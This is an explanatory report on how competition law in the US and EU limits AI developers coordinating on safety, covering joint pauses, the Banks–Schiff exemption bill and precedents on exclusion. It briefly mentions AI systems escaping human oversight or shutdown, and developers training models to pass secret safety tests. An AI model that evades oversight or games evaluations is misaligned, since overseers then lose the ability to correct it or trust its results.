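Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development", a category that fits a joint pause in AI development fairly well.

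An agreement can be exempt from the EU ban on anticompetitive agreements if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers might argue that customers benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but they would also have to show that pausing development together was indispensable. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

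A case about diesel cars shows which kinds of cooperation the European Commission allows between rivals. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for cooperating with Daimler on exhaust-cleaning systems, which use a liquid called AdBlue. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to them agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tanks or discussing the quality of the liquid.

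AI developers could similarly agree on how to measure a dangerous ability. They would face a much greater legal risk if they agreed that nobody would exceed the minimum level of safety, and a competition authority familiar with the diesel case will want to know which kind of agreement they have made.

### From warnings to pauses

The table ranks joint acts by how likely they are to break American law. The ratings are rough judgements, because much depends on the details of an agreement and no court has ruled on a similar agreement in the AI industry.

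| Joint act | Legal risk | Main worry for a competition authority | Effect on free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Conversations stray into prices or release dates | Small, since members gain from sharing anyway |
| Setting common test standards | Low to moderate | The standard keeps out a competitor's product | Makes carelessness easier to see |
| Inspecting one another | Moderate | Rivals learn each other's plans | Exposes careless firms |
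| Excluding a non-member | High if the firm can't compete without what it loses | Rivals use safety as an excuse to ruin a competitor | Can punish careless firms |
| Agreeing to pause | Highest | Customers get fewer or later products | Removes the advantage of speed if everyone complies |

Competition law gives rivals the most freedom to share warnings, which resembles a coordination game and needs little enforcement. It most tightly restricts joint pauses and the exclusion of other firms, the measures developers would need most in a prisoner's dilemma.

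#### Information, standards and inspection

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same reasoning could cover warnings about misuse, safety incidents and flaws in AI models. Discussions of release dates, spending on training or the pace of development are riskier.

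Companies have been cautious even about sharing warnings. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Meserole said antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter it. Fear of the law may not be the only reason. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation.

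Common test standards are usually lawful if they help customers compare products and leave each company free to decide when to release its own. Inspection is riskier because an inspector from a rival might learn what a developer plans to release and when, and the rival could then match that pace without anyone proposing a deal. Permanent inspection staff who report safety faults but not commercial plans would reduce the risk. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised are less of a problem because each company can admit them without an agreement with its competitors.

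#### Exclusion

Expelling a company from a joint body is not automatically illegal. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court said that such an expulsion would normally be illegal per se only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete.

Under this test, developers could probably expel a careless company from a discussion group, but the company could ignore that punishment. It could not ignore being expelled from the only insurer that sells compulsory cover, but that expulsion would be much harder to defend.

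### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed plan for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and any developer whose model failed would pause certain work. The others would hear about the failure and pause related work. They would all resume only after studying the danger, adding safeguards and reaching agreed safety thresholds.

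A developer that finds a danger and stops alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly or keep quiet about what it finds. It has less reason to do so if the others stop too. A company that is already behind might then be too eager to report a danger, so somebody independent would have to check its findings.

Stopping the others also creates most of the legal trouble. A developer whose own model had passed every test would hold back work that customers wanted because it had promised its competitors to do so. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, and their legal risks differ:

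- **Voluntary pausing.** Developers respond to public pressure, and each decides for itself whether to stop. This involves no agreement, although a court might infer one if the companies had discussed how long each would wait.
- **A signed agreement.** Developers promise one another to pause if a model fails. A court could easily treat this as a restriction of output.
- **A shared auditor.** Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. The auditor can keep their secrets apart, but competitors who coordinate through a middleman have still coordinated.
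- **A legal requirement.** A law makes developers run the tests and pause when a model fails. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, and American law generally protects their right to lobby for it together.

Alaga and Schuett think coordinated pausing is promising, but they name antitrust law as one of the main obstacles. Legislation would remove that obstacle and bind companies that refused to sign an agreement, but developers can't pass it themselves.

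### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes him as requesting a narrow waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety measures. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

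OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Lehane said this about the company's current safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those discussions seem to have been about cooperating on safety, not about a general slowdown. Amodei's proposal also included limits on computing power and on using AI to build better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore disagree less than it seems, since existing law could allow the discussions but forbid the limits.

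FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern.

Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job under President Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products and that the law already allows legitimate work on safety. He is right that each company can make its own models safer, and his answer covers precautions that are worth their cost to a company acting alone. It does not address precautions that a company will adopt only if its rivals do too. In the five-developer model, for example, each company can afford care at a cost of 20, but none chooses to pay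 for it alone.

Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that developers already have more room to work together than the dispute suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan. An answer often takes months, according to Just Security, but it could come faster. In 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer questions about joint responses to Covid within seven days.

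But a favourable answer would not stop a customer or a state government from suing. It would also cover only the plan the developers had described to the agencies, and plans in AI change quickly. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made companies' lawyers even more uncertain.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an exemption from competition law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help each other address certain serious AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

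The list of risks covers theft of models by China and other hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes AI systems that people can no longer oversee or switch off, and systems that improve themselves in ways that could lead to these dangers.

The bill would therefore legalise something close to Alaga and Schuett's signed agreement. The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention joint delays. Google and several AI safety groups support the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of those groups, said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats.

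Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department a written description of the risk and the proposed limits, but they would not have to wait for approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with only an insubstantial part of their conduct, if any, serving another purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

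Firms in a community of fate could find it hard to prove that safety is their only purpose. They cooperate partly because a rival's disaster would ruin their own businesses, and every joint pause also reduces competition between them. An email in which an executive welcomed the chance to save money on computing could be the main evidence in a lawsuit. Depending on how strictly a court applied the exclusive-purpose requirement, it might reject almost any pause or accept a cartel with a persuasive safety justification.

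The bill would probably not let developers punish an outsider. Its clause on sharing information expressly does not permit boycotts, and its clause on delays covers only limits on AI itself. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. Developers could perhaps write a penalty for cheating into their own agreement, but it would not apply to a company that never signed. Courts would normally refuse to enforce such a penalty if the agreement were an illegal restraint.

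The public might not learn about a pause, because the bill would exempt the notices from freedom-of-information requests and require the government to withhold them. Some secrecy is sensible, since a notice might describe how to misuse a model. But customers harmed by an agreement would find it hard to challenge if they didn't know it existed.

An American exemption would not bind the European Commission. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 101 or apply the pause only where it was legal, and an agreement to stop training a model would be awkward to limit by region.

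#### Its progress in Congress

The proposed AI antitrust exemption had not become law by 1 December 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg also reported that the bill included the proposal, but cited only one unnamed person, and whether the exemption survived later negotiations is unclear.

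MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House of Representatives passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. After Democrats won both chambers in November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add chip export limits to the bill. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

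### Power to punish, power to exclude

A safety group that can't punish its members may end up like Responsible Care, which never expelled a member and did not reduce pollution. But a group with that power may use it against competitors, even if its members sincerely believe they are protecting the public.

In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in a code that many state and local governments adopted as law. There was some scientific reason to worry that the plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire. But makers of steel conduit also stood to lose business, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found the largest steel-conduit maker liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

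Gomez's complaint that the leading AI companies want to write the rules is plausible for the same reason. A standard can favor those companies even if they don't rig the vote on it. Suppose a testing standard costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the tests, while one with $100 million would spend half. The large company could sincerely support the standard for its safety benefits and still gain if small competitors went out of business.

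Cohere and other small companies would be wrong, though, to conclude that every expensive rule is a trick, because a small developer's model can help someone make a weapon just as a large developer's can. Rules that apply only to models above a certain level of dangerous ability would spare most small companies but still cover any that had built a dangerous model.

Government supervision addresses both worries to some extent. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules for stockbrokers, and courts have sometimes held that such supervision displaces antitrust law. The planned Standards Authority would start without a government supervisor, so if it expelled a member, it would have less protection from antitrust law and less outside restraint on its reasons. But supervisors can become too friendly with the companies they oversee, or drop a safety rule because the government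 wants to win a race.

Australia's competition authority has a procedure that could suit joint pauses better than the private notices in the Banks–Schiff bill. It can approve an agreement that might otherwise be illegal if the public benefit outweighs the harm. It publishes the application, invites objections and normally sets an expiry date. In March 2020 it took only days to give supermarkets temporary permission to coordinate supplies, but not prices. A similar procedure for AI could let developers pause quickly and require them to justify a longer pause in public.

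Letting any developer that met the standard join and vote would help a company like Cohere. Admitting companies that did not meet it would repeat the problem of Responsible Care, which attracted the dirtier firms. The group would therefore need the power to expel members, and any member facing expulsion should be told the accusation and have a chance to answer it. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing.

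Published standards would let outsiders see whether a rule addressed a real danger or just described how the largest companies already worked. Some tests have to stay secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them or a criminal could learn from them. The group could still publish the dangers it tests for, the level at which a model fails and how many of each company's models have failed. If members' models kept passing while non-members' models kept failing, the supervisor could have someone else repeat the tests.
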